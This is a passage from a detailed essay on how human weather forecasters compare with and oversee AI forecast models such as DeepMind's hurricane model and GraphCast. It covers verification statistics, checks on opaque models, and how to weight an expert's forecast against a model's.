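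The gap between forecasters and MOS had been narrowing since MOS became routine in 1972. That winter it widened again, and the forecasters issued the best rain probabilities the region had ever had. People are unlikely to recover a lost skill in four months because of a league table, so much of what Snellman called cancer looks like reduced effort. Reduced effort is also one of the likelier explanations for the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists. But this was a single winter, the set of stations changed from year to year, and every office in the comparison took part, so there was no control group.

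The region also compared forecasts for 16 airports during 1976. When the cloud ceiling was below 1,000 feet, the forecasters had predicted it 28% of the time and MOS only 11%. When visibility was below three miles, the forecasters had predicted it about a third of the time and MOS 13%. Pilots care a great deal about such conditions, but the two sets of ceiling forecasts received almost equal scores on the Weather Service's standard measure, 67.3 and 66.6, because the weather was good about nine times out of ten.

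Some of the forecasters' advantage came from predicting bad weather more often than MOS did. According to the tables in Snellman's paper, MOS predicted poor visibility about 40% as often as it occurred, and the forecasters predicted it about 84% as often. This correction was useful, but a statistician could have achieved much of the same correction by adjusting the MOS equations.

### Better forecasts, smaller gains

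Thirty years later, Harvey Stern of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology reviewed the prediction in *The future role of humans in the weather forecasting process* (Stern, 2007). He concluded that the erosion of gains Snellman had feared "did not take place" and that forecasts had kept getting more accurate. But Stern treated the prediction as unconditional, whereas Snellman's fear was about what would happen if forecasters were pushed out. Forecasters in the 2000s were still revising forecasts by hand, so that condition had hardly been met. The improvement is consistent with the hopeful half of Snellman's prediction, but it is a weak test of his warning about erosion.

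Stern also noted that forecasters were finding it harder to improve on their guidance, citing Baars and Mass (2005) among others. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) cites Baars and Mass both to show that automated forecasts may surpass human skill and among the arguments against replacing forecasters. Both readings can be reasonable, since a forecaster who adds little on an average day may add a lot on a bad one.

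It is tempting to read a shrinking gain as a sign of deskilling, but better models produce the same pattern. Suppose that a forecaster makes a forecast from the observations alone, with a mean squared error of H, and that the model's forecast has a mean squared error of M. If the two sets of errors are unbiased and unrelated, the best weighted average of the two forecasts has an error of

HM / (H + M)

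and the gain over guidance, measured in squared error, is M / (H + M). The table uses made-up numbers to show what happens when the model improves, when the forecaster gets worse, and when both happen together.

| | Forecaster alone (H) | Model alone (M) | Issued forecast | Gain over guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Model improves | 100 | 25 | 20 | 20% |
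| Forecaster declines | 400 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Both | 400 | 25 | 23.5 | 6% |

A better model and a worse forecaster each reduce the gain to 20%, but they can be distinguished because the issued forecast becomes more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. When both changes happen at once, the issued forecast has less than half its original error, even though the forecaster's own squared error has quadrupled. Deskilling therefore cannot be inferred from a shrinking gain or ruled out by rising accuracy of the kind that Stern reported.

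One cannot calculate a forecaster's own error from real records of the model's error and the issued forecast's error, although one could with numbers as tidy as these. Forecasters do not weight their guidance perfectly, and their errors overlap with the model's because, as Stern points out, most forecasting methods rest on similar physical principles.

### The forecasts that nobody needed to issue

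To measure H directly, a weather service would have to ask forecasters to write down a forecast before they opened the guidance, on ordinary shifts, for years. It would also have to score these forecasts the same way as the official ones. This takes forecasters' time and produces forecasts that the public never sees, so a busy office has little reason to do it.

The long public archives mostly record forecasts made with guidance. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page offers the errors of individual official forecasts back to 1970, but the specialists had guidance when they made them. A Canadian experiment by Purcell put a meteorologist back into a forecast that had become automatic, but that meteorologist also relied on models and began each day by working out how well they had been doing lately. Snellman's chart of national scores includes ten years of forecasts from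 before numerical guidance was available, 1948 to 1957. They could serve as a rough baseline, although a forecaster who repeated the exercise now would have satellite pictures and far more observations.

Stern proposed a system that would keep the forecaster's number separate and average it mechanically with the computer's, instead of letting the forecaster adjust the computer's forecast. In his example, a statistical model gives a 62% chance of rain and the US global model implies 100%, which average to 81%. Averaging that with the previous day's 65% gives 73%, and averaging again with the forecaster's 47% gives 60%. A service that stored its forecasters' own estimates would know much more about them than one that stored only the final averages. Those estimates would be unaided forecasts only if the forecasters made them before looking at the guidance. A service that has kept unaided forecasts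 would have some of the best evidence on whether experts lose skill.

### From writing forecasts to supervising a blend

Forecasters' work has changed so much that "the forecaster's skill" may not mean the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1977. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) describes how US forecasters, who used to write their forecasts as text, moved from the late 1990s to editing *grids*, maps of numbers from which software produces the text. Forecasters said that making these products could take up more of the job than diagnosing the weather. Someone could therefore spend twenty years mostly gaining experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast. The paper distinguishes this from experience in working out what the atmosphere is doing, and says that forecasters with the latter add the most to the guidance when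 dangerous weather is imminent.

One suggestion at a 2004 forum of meteorologists was that they become "forecast managers", who would work like airline pilots, letting the system run itself and stepping in at critical moments. If the computers or the data failed, they would go back to forecasting in the traditional way, which assumes that they would still be able to. Snellman had raised this problem in 1977, when he compared a forecaster who accepts guidance until a crisis arrives to an athlete who plays in the big games without ever practising.

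By 2022, US forecasters could start from the National Blend of Models, an automated combination of model forecasts corrected for their usual biases. They still chose which model or blend to start from and could edit the result. Stuart and colleagues expected that, as the inputs improved, forecasters would edit them only for high-impact events, and asked whether editing an automated forecast counted as forecasting.

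*The changing role of operational meteorologists* (Sturrock and Griffiths, 2020) describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has also moved from labour-intensive forecasting to a more streamlined process. Its case study describes meteorologists using their judgement to modify a forecast that would otherwise have been largely automated.

In *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, Steve Ramsdale of Britain's Met Office describes research that uses machine learning to direct meteorologists to the hazards that most need their attention. He says the research draws on an archive of the office's severe weather warnings. Those warnings record what experienced people thought was dangerous. If a model later directs where meteorologists look, new warnings will partly reflect the model's output, and will be less useful for training the next model or for judging the meteorologists.

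Selective editing also makes the gain over guidance harder to interpret. If forecasters leave 95% of forecasts unchanged, their gain on those is zero, and the overall gain will be close to zero even if they greatly improve the other 5%. A service that works this way needs to score the edited forecasts separately, comparing each with the automated version it replaced.

### The hurricane centre's first seasons with DeepMind's model

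The National Hurricane Center was forecasting very well before it adopted the new AI models. Its Atlantic track forecasts in 2024 set accuracy records at every lead time (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). The centre then tested AI models with outside partners before using any for operational decisions, as the science officer Wallace Hogsett told the National Weather Service. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that it began using them in late June 2025. In 2026, he said, it added DeepMind's to some of the consensus forecasts that specialists use for track and strength.

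The centre's own review of 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), lets readers calculate the specialists' gain over DeepMind's model on the same set of forecasts. Positive numbers mean the official forecast had the smaller average error.

| Lead time | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
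|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −4% | +2% | +14% | +14% |
| 24 hours | −18% | +1% | +1% | +8% |
| 48 hours | −19% | −6% | −7% | +10% |
| 72 hours | −22% | −16% | 0% | +19% |
| 96 hours | −2% | −37% | +1% | +9% |
| 120 hours | +3% | −28% | +7% | +15% |

The review says that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the specialists on Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead. The average error at three days was 81.4 nautical miles for the official forecast and 66.5 for the model, which seems more than a slight difference. But the samples are small, with 103 Atlantic forecasts at three days and 59 at five, and many of these are successive forecasts for the same storm.

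The 2025 season in the eastern Pacific shows why gain over the best model is not enough to judge specialists by. The centre's track forecasts there set accuracy records at every lead time from one day to five, yet the specialists' gain was dismal. The records do not show that the specialists had become more skilful, because the storms were somewhat easier than usual to forecast and they had DeepMind's forecasts for most of the season.

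If the specialists had weighted all their guidance perfectly, they would have done at least as well as the model. In 2025 they had a good excuse for falling short, because nobody knew at the start of the season which model would turn out best, and DeepMind's was not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific. The excuse is weaker for 2026. By 6 September, according to Local 10, DeepMind's model was again ahead of every other publicly available track model, in the central Pacific as well as the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, and it was still ahead of the official forecast.

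In 2025, the specialists' average Atlantic track error was lower than that of an older aid, the bias-corrected consensus HCCA, at every lead time up to four days, and 7% lower at three days. Some of the improvement probably came from DeepMind's model, which the specialists could see but the consensus forecasts did not yet include. Good judgement may also have contributed. Over 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts were about as skilful as the main consensus forecasts.

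### Where the specialists still add accuracy

The specialists' clearest advantage over DeepMind's model is in forecasting storm strength. In the eastern Pacific, their 2025 forecasts were better than the model's at every lead time. In the Atlantic, they were clearly better 12 hours ahead, when the latest observations ought to help most, and the two were close after that.

They also did well on *rapid intensification*, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts with the *critical success index*, the number of correct forecasts of rapid intensification divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Unlike the airport score that Snellman complained about, the index does not count correct forecasts that nothing will happen. For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts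 predicted more of the episodes and had a higher index than the guidance. Most of that period came before the centre used DeepMind's model, so the comparison is mainly with older guidance.

The specialists' preference for small changes is also visible in the official Atlantic track forecast. From 2023 to 2025 it changed less from one cycle to the next than the US, European and British models or HCCA, and it had a lower error than all of them. Brown told AFP, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that individual models can "wildly flip" from cycle to cycle. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a county may reasonably prefer a steady forecast, even if it is a few miles worse on average.

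The centre's forecasters and DeepMind's model did about equally well on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. The steering currents were weak and the models disagreed widely, but four days before landfall the centre forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles. Slides from NOAA, the centre's parent agency, rate DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable to the official ones or slightly better, and considerably better than those of the other individual models. The official forecast also beat nearly all the available models.

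A year later, the specialists were right to follow DeepMind's model on Isaias. A full week before the storm formed, the model's forecasts had indicated that one could form. But because the specialists followed the model, nobody can now say what track they would have forecast by themselves, so Isaias is poor evidence about their own skill at forecasting tracks. It would have been an ideal storm for an unaided forecast, because the models disagreed.

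Brown argues that AI makes the specialist more important than ever, because an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's present structure. That fairly describes what the specialists contributed in 2025 and 2026, but it may not stay true for long. Google's newer model, WeatherNext 3, takes in live satellite and other observations directly, according to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting*.

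### What forecasters say about the models

Forecasters had mixed feelings about AI guidance before they used it for hurricanes. Between October 2021 and July 2023, Cains and colleagues interviewed 29 US National Weather Service forecasters about prototype AI guidance, 16 of them about severe storms and 13 about coastal fog. According to McGovern's summary in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, most were open to using it if it helped them forecast better, and some cared much less about how a product worked than about how well its forecasts matched what happened. They also worried that the models were too much of a black box, that people would rely on them in situations they weren't trained for, and that the models would miss rare events.

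Forecasters also worried about "lack of hands-on experience". This could mean too little practice with the new tools or too little practice at forecasting, and managers would need to respond differently to each. The interviews show what forecasters feared, not that anyone had lost skill, and they took place before the hurricane centre began using models like DeepMind's.

The unease has persisted even though the models are now successful. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said in a public-radio report carried by KJZZ that depending on them "makes us a little uncomfortable", because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right. According to McGovern, forecasters come to trust new guidance gradually, by getting to know it, examining it outside live forecasting, and then watching how it performs on real weather. A model updated every few months may not stay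 the same long enough for forecasters to develop that trust.

Forecasters' impressions of a forecast can also differ from its measured accuracy. In a 2024 experiment that McGovern describes, forecasters and researchers compared seven-day forecasts from the physics-based US global model with those from three AI models, including GraphCast. They rated the US model best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on four. They preferred the US model more often than it scored best on objective measures, probably because its maps had more realistic detail. As the earlier rain example suggests, a smooth forecast can have a lower average error than a realistic-looking one. Distrusting smooth maps made sense with older models, but an experienced forecaster who still does so may reject the more accurate forecast.

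The Met Office says that AI models complement physics-based ones and do not replace them. It has signed a multi-year agreement with Google for its scientists to assess WeatherNext 3 in experimental settings. It also says that new AI techniques must pass its existing validation before forecasters use them operationally. The Met Office's *AI in weather science* says that meteorologists keep "a vital role" in validating and issuing forecasts. In its November 2026 statement, the Met Office went further and called them indispensable, partly because they decide what to do when models disagree.

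## Judging a forecast without seeing inside the model

The Met Office relies on its meteorologists to decide what to do when models disagree, and they increasingly have to do so without being able to follow how one of the models reached its forecast. They can still check an opaque model's forecast from the outside, in this order:

1. Check the data that went into the model.
2. Look up how accurate the model has been in similar situations.
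3. Compare the forecast with others that are unlikely to share its errors.
4. Test whether the parts of the forecast are physically or logically consistent with one another.
5. Where access allows, change an input and see whether the forecast responds sensibly.

An office can compile the accuracy record before the season starts. Rerunning the model with changed inputs usually takes too long for a three-hour forecast cycle, so it is better done between storms. Each check requires a different skill, and an institution that loses one of these skills can no longer do the check that depends on it.

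### Checking the inputs

Even a good model will probably forecast the wrong track if it starts with the storm in the wrong place. Comparing models may not reveal this error, because learned and physics-based models often start from the same estimate of the atmosphere.

When a weather station stops reporting during a storm, the missing data can make the wind appear to have dropped. *Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) explains that the highest wind speed observed over Ireland during Storm Éowyn appeared to drop early on 24 January 2025 because the station at Mace Head had stopped reporting. In October 2025, Storm Amy's winds put a station on the Scottish island of Tiree out of action. A forecaster who knows the stations would check the neighbouring ones before concluding that the wind had eased.

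Forecasters also need to know what data the model doesn't receive. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean model that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images, the location and the date. It receives no wind or humidity data, and its forecast for a place depends on radar data from within about 150 km. Rain moving at 60 km an hour crosses that distance in two and a half hours, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the model's forecasts may be guesses from three hours onward. Its score for heavy rain, on a scale where 1 is perfect, falls from 0.60 at one hour to 0.13 at six. A forecaster who knows about this limit can check satellite images for weather further upwind.

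To judge an opaque model's forecast, experts must keep the ability to read raw observations and know how instruments fail. Hurricane specialists still practise this at the start of every forecast cycle. In a hospital, a doctor who has examined the patient can use a similar skill to spot a typing error in a blood result fed to a risk model.

### The model's record in similar situations

A model's average accuracy can hide serious weaknesses. Take two imaginary temperature models, with root-mean-square errors in degrees:

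| | Ordinary days (95%) | Extreme days (5%) | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.37 |
| Model B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.47 |

Model A's overall error is √(0.95 × 2.0² + 0.05 × 6.0²) = √5.60, or about 2.37. It has the lower overall error because extreme days are rare, but it is far worse on those days, when people most need a good forecast. If 7% of days were extreme instead of 5%, Model B would have the lower overall error.

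A service that issues heat warnings might therefore prefer Model B on extreme days and Model A on the rest. But nobody knows for certain which days will be extreme, so the service needs to sort each model's record by what forecasters know when they issue the forecast, such as the season, the lead time, the weather pattern and how unusual the predicted temperature is.

The expert's job is then to recognise what kind of situation this is and to notice when it resembles nothing in the record, which takes wide knowledge of past weather. In 2024 GraphCast and the European centre's learned model, AIFS, predicted extreme rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers attribute this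 success to similar events elsewhere in the training data. A forecaster who knew only Dubai's weather would have been too quick to dismiss the forecast.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies that compared learned and physics-based forecasts, including some that combined the two. Their findings give a forecaster a rough starting point:

| | Learned models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
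|---|---|---|
| Extreme temperatures | In the tropics, in summer heat, at short to medium range | At high latitudes, and over much land at longer range |
| Strong winds | Average accuracy in some regions | Peak winds in storms |
| Heavy rain | Location, if the model has fine resolution | The most extreme amounts, in single forecasts |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Strength |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | Location | Size and strength |

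Few of these studies tested the newer learned models that produce ensembles. A local record is better still, but it can contain very few cases. Kim and colleagues sorted their model's results by five types of rainfall and found that its one-hour forecasts were best for cyclones passing inland, but their data for the year contained only 24 examples of that type.

### Weather that breaks records

One might expect learned models to struggle most with weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which a team in Shanghai developed, along with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They compared these with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

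A temperature or wind speed counted as a record if it went beyond anything in the reanalysis for that grid square and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares, so these are not all separate events.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at nearly all lead times. The gap was widest at short lead times, when forecasts should be most accurate.

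The learned models underestimated how often the weather would break records and by how much. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which it broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less. It was as if the learned models' forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues presented plots in May 2026 that show roughly how large the errors are for all four models together, at lead times up to ten days. The scale for temperature errors runs to 4°C for all days, 8°C for heat records and 10°C for cold records. The scale for wind errors runs to 1.8 metres per second for all days and 7 metres per second for records.

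Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the study a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that its three learned models belonged to an older generation.

### The trap of scoring only the disasters

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison covers only cases in which a record was broken. Scoring forecasts only on those cases rewards anyone who always predicts extremes.

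A forecaster whose employer looks only at the disasters does best to keep predicting them, a problem that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Suppose a town reaches 40°C on one day in 20 and 30°C on the others, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. One forecaster predicts 40°C every day, and another always predicts the average, 30.5°C. On the hot days, the first is exactly right and the second is 9.5 degrees too low. Over all days, however, the first has a root-mean-square error of 9.7 degrees, compared with 2.2 for the second.

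The imaginary Model B may be better on extreme days because it predicts extremes too often, which would also explain its larger errors on ordinary days. Before choosing Model B, a service should count how many of the extremes the model predicted did not occur.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, made this count for forecasts from 2022. (Zhongwei Zhang, who led the study of records, is one of the authors.) They tested Microsoft's Aurora in place of Fuxi. Their published rates imply the following results for every 100 heat records that occurred, with lead times from one to ten days pooled:

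| | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught about 26 more records than Aurora but raised about 88 more false alarms. For a service that uses either model's forecasts without adjustment, HRES is the better choice if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Otherwise, Aurora is better. Messori and colleagues cite a study of temperature and wind that supports this reasoning. It found HRES more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, and AIFS more valuable where protection is expensive.

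The choice of score can reverse the ranking. HRES usually came first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the cases where a record was broken. At longer lead times, it came last under a score that also counts false alarms and can penalise them three times as heavily as misses. That score is also biased, because it favours models trained to minimise squared error. A service that fears missed disasters more than false alarms should not use it.

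The models contained roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather contained somewhat less. They differed mainly in how readily they predicted a record. A forecaster who knows that GraphCast tends to predict records less readily can therefore treat a forecast just short of the record as a serious warning. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, statistically corrected each model's forecasts before comparing them, and found GraphCast and Fuxi more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings. Because they fitted the corrections to the same data they used for the comparison, the results show the forecasts' potential rather than what an office would have achieved at the time.

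Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection and also compared HRES with the learned models on measures that count false alarms. HRES still did better. It also did better in a check limited to cases where both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record, but this check is less convincing because it leaves out every false alarm that HRES alone raised.

### Tests of newer models

Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke suspected newer models, which forecast a range of outcomes, would have similar trouble with unprecedented weather. Later evidence suggests they were wrong about heat.

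Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared two Google DeepMind ensemble models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts from 2022 for up to five days ahead. For the probability of a heat record three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the European ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. The Brier score counts false alarms, so these models did not score better simply by predicting more records.

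Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every run in the European ensemble, depending on the lead time. The figure was 9% to 17% for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for its GenCast. On the records, the average forecast from each DeepMind ensemble had a root-mean-square error of 1.4 to 2.9°C, versus 2.8 to 4.1°C for the European one. After a standard statistical correction, the European ensemble missed about as many records as DeepMind's, but its probability forecasts were still less accurate.

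These results depend partly on which dataset of past weather the forecasts are checked against. The European centre's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records for the year and its reanalysis contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. DeepMind's models were clearly ahead when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, which those versions had trained on. With the reanalysis, the results were mixed. DeepMind's models were ahead again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by less. About half of the station records were above every run in their ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the European ensemble.

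The study covers one year and one variable, temperature, which is easier to forecast than rain or gusts because it varies smoothly from place to place. Messori and colleagues, who reviewed only published studies, found few independent tests of the newer ensembles and still favoured physics-based models for records and for the strength of very intense events. Forecasters now have little reason to assume that the latest ensembles will underestimate record heat, but they can still sensibly suspect that a learned model's peak winds and extreme rainfall totals are too low.

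### Forecasts that do not share the same errors

Agreement among models is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that the three learned models tended to err on the same records, possibly because they had trained on the same data. Suppose that each of three models misses 70% of heat records. All three would miss a given record 34% of the time (0.7³) if their misses were unrelated, but 70% of the time if they always missed the same ones. When three learned models agree that no record will be broken, their agreement may therefore be little stronger evidence than one model's forecast.

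A physics-based model is a better check on a learned one, and sometimes the two make opposite errors. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison over the South China Sea in which Pangu-Weather made bands of strong low-level wind too weak and the European model made them too strong. But the two kinds of model may still start from the same bad estimate.

To use this check, an expert needs to know which models share training data, starting data or methods. A forecaster's own forecast, made from the observations before opening the guidance, is useful too. Making an unaided forecast is probably the skill most at risk, because an ordinary shift no longer requires it. (How much weight each forecast should get is a separate decision.)

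### Physical and logical consistency

A forecast's figures must be consistent with each other, and people can check this without seeing inside the model. If a hospital's model gives a patient a 20% chance of dying within 30 days and a 15% chance of dying within 90, at least one of the figures is wrong.

In weather, many of the constraints come from physics. Steep differences in pressure drive strong winds, for instance, so a forecast of a deep storm with weak winds around it is suspect. Karmouche and colleagues found something like this in two versions of AIFS. Both predicted the broad structure of Storm Éowyn well. But as the storm crossed Ireland, bringing damaging winds, both versions weakened the winds about 1.5 km above the ground near its centre, even though the pressure there was only about 4 hectopascals too high. The winds did not weaken this way in the physics-based forecast or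 in the forecasting centre's analysis of the real storm.

This kind of fault often comes from training for a low average error, which over-smooths forecasts. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes how researchers there and at the Alan Turing Institute trained a model, FastNet, to avoid blurring cold fronts and the centres of storms. As more developers do this, consistency will become a weaker test, because wrong forecasts will look realistic too.

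An inconsistency in a forecast should make a forecaster distrust the part it affects, but not necessarily the rest. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues write that, three to four days ahead, learned models blurred the sharp edge of the front but predicted its timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. A forecaster who rejected the learned forecasts because of the blurring and relied on the physics-based ones would have warned people too late.

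This check needs a working knowledge of atmospheric physics, which is different from familiarity with a particular model's maps. Someone who has only seen smooth fronts may not realise that anything is missing.

### Changing an input

A forecaster who can run the model can move a storm slightly east in the starting conditions, or make it a little stronger, and see whether the forecast changes in a plausible way. Many users do not have the access to do this. The forecaster also has to understand cause and effect in the atmosphere well enough to know roughly what should happen. It is best to write down the expected response before running the model, since almost any response can seem reasonable afterwards.

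Changes to the model's starting conditions should be small and realistic. Warming a single grid square by ten degrees creates an atmosphere that could not exist, and a strange forecast from it may reveal little about how the model handles real weather. An ensemble already contains many runs with slightly different starting conditions. If the runs that start with a stronger storm all turn north and the others continue west, the forecaster knows to check the storm's observed strength again.

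Developers can also test a model by changing its training data. Messori and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained FourCastNet, a learned model, on data without any strong tropical cyclones. The model then predicted Category 5 storms poorly. Few forecast offices have the resources to repeat this experiment, but they could ask their provider whether anyone has.

### What feature maps show forecasters

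Software can also produce a *feature map*, which colours the parts of the input that most influenced a forecast. Kim and colleagues tested several ways of making such maps for the Korean rain model. They erased the areas each map marked as most important and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Erasing the areas marked by a method called integrated gradients worsened the forecasts most, which is good evidence that its maps identified data the model used.

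A map can accurately show where the influential data were and still be hard to interpret. One map highlighted the area around a mountain range where moist air from two seas was converging, which made sense to the experts. Another highlighted the edge of the radar's range, most likely because rain was arriving from beyond it. The experts had to work out the reason for each highlighted area from their own knowledge of the weather.

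Four forecasters at the Korean weather service tried versions of the system with and without explanations. They trusted the forecasts more with explanations, but found the feature maps hard to understand and doubted they would use them in practice. They also doubted they would use maps of the model's confidence. Interpreting these displays took effort, and forecasters often have to decide quickly.

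When Kim and colleagues asked Korean forecasters what they wanted, one of the main requests was for the model's record in different kinds of rain. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use in Operational Forecasting* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar priority among some of the US forecasters interviewed about AI guidance. A good table of past errors is probably more useful to a busy forecaster than a feature map.

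The Korean study measured opinions, so it cannot show whether explanations help forecasters reject wrong forecasts. Greater trust is harmful when the forecast is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments outside forecasting, which give mixed results. When people checked factual claims with an AI system's help, highlighting the words that influenced its answer did little to improve their judgement and sometimes led them to follow demonstrably wrong advice. In some experiments, telling people that the system was uncertain reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

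A weather service could find out whether feature maps help its own forecasters tell good forecasts from bad by testing them on a set of past forecasts that includes both. Half of the forecasters would see the forecasts with feature maps and half without. The service would count how many good and bad forecasts each group rejected, because an explanation that makes people reject everything doesn't help them.

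### Written reasons from language models

Language models can attach written reasons to their forecasts. A model asked whether a government will fall by June might give a 30% chance and three paragraphs about the coalition's finances. Such explanations are much easier to read than a feature map and sound like a colleague's reasoning, but they are also outputs of the model and may not describe how it arrived at 30%.

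Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment on how people use such reasons, asking 208 online workers to judge an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. For each of eight claims, the workers decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some saw a written case for the verdict, some a written account of why the system was more or less certain, and some only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on.

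People rated those documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the system was right. Those who had a written explanation used the documents less often, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. This is sensible if people can recognise a bad explanation, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may give them no reason to open the documents. The more participants trusted the system, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents.

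The way the researchers produced the explanations is a reason for caution. They instructed the model to explain each verdict by referring to the documents, gave it three examples to imitate, and then edited the results for structure and length. This can produce a good summary of the evidence, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the summary matches how the model reached the verdict. The explanations of certainty were more closely connected to the model's workings, because the method first identified which points of agreement and conflict in the documents had affected the model's certainty.

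The experiment did not test whether either kind of explanation matched how the model worked. An institution can partly test this by changing the facts an explanation cites. If the explanation attributes a 30% forecast to the coalition's finances, staff can remove the financial news from the input and run the model several times, since its answers may vary anyway. If the forecast stays at 30%, the finances probably mattered less than the explanation suggested. If it changes, the finances had some influence, but facts missing from the explanation may have had more.

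Until a model has passed many such tests, an analyst should treat its written reasons as claims to verify. Some may be true and useful even if the model didn't use them to make the forecast. To verify them, the analyst must be able to find and weigh the evidence without the model's help.

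## When to follow, adjust or overrule the model

An expert who has checked an opaque model's forecast may still disagree with it. Suppose the model predicts a peak wind of 90 knots for a storm, and a forecaster working from the observations estimates 105. The forecasting office could issue 90, 105 or something in between. The best choice depends on how accurate the model and the forecaster have been, and on how often they make the same mistakes.

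### How much weight an expert's forecast deserves

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They used each set's past errors to decide its weight. An institution can use the same approach to tell when an expert's forecast is worth adding to a model's.

Let m and h be the spreads (standard deviations) of the model's errors and the human expert's errors, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors. Assume that neither forecast is biased. If the expert's forecast has a weight of w and the model's has 1 − w, the squared error spread of the combined forecast is

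w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rmh

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this smallest:

w = (m² − rmh) / (m² + h² − 2rmh)

This is positive only if r is below m/h. An expert as accurate as the model is therefore worth including unless the two always make identical errors. An expert whose errors are one and a half times as large as the model's is worth including only if r is below two-thirds. The table shows this second expert, with m = 2 and h = 3.

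| Correlation (r) | Best weight for the expert | Error spread at that weight | Error spread of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 1.81 | 1.96 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 1.92 | 2.11 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 1.99 | 2.25 |

The office should issue about 94 knots for the storm if the correlation is 0.2, but 91 if it is 0.6. At 0.6, the forecaster's input barely reduces the error spread below the model's 2.

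Forecasters who start from the model's forecast tend to repeat its errors. If this raises the correlation between their errors and the model's from 0.2 to 0.6, the office's error spread rises by only about 10%, which is hard to notice in one season of storms. Improvements in the model can hide this loss completely, just as they can hide a decline in skill. If the model's error spread falls from 2.4 to 2.0 while the forecaster stops adding anything, the office's error spread still falls slightly, from 2.05 to 2.0. Forecasters can stop adding anything before they have lost any skill.

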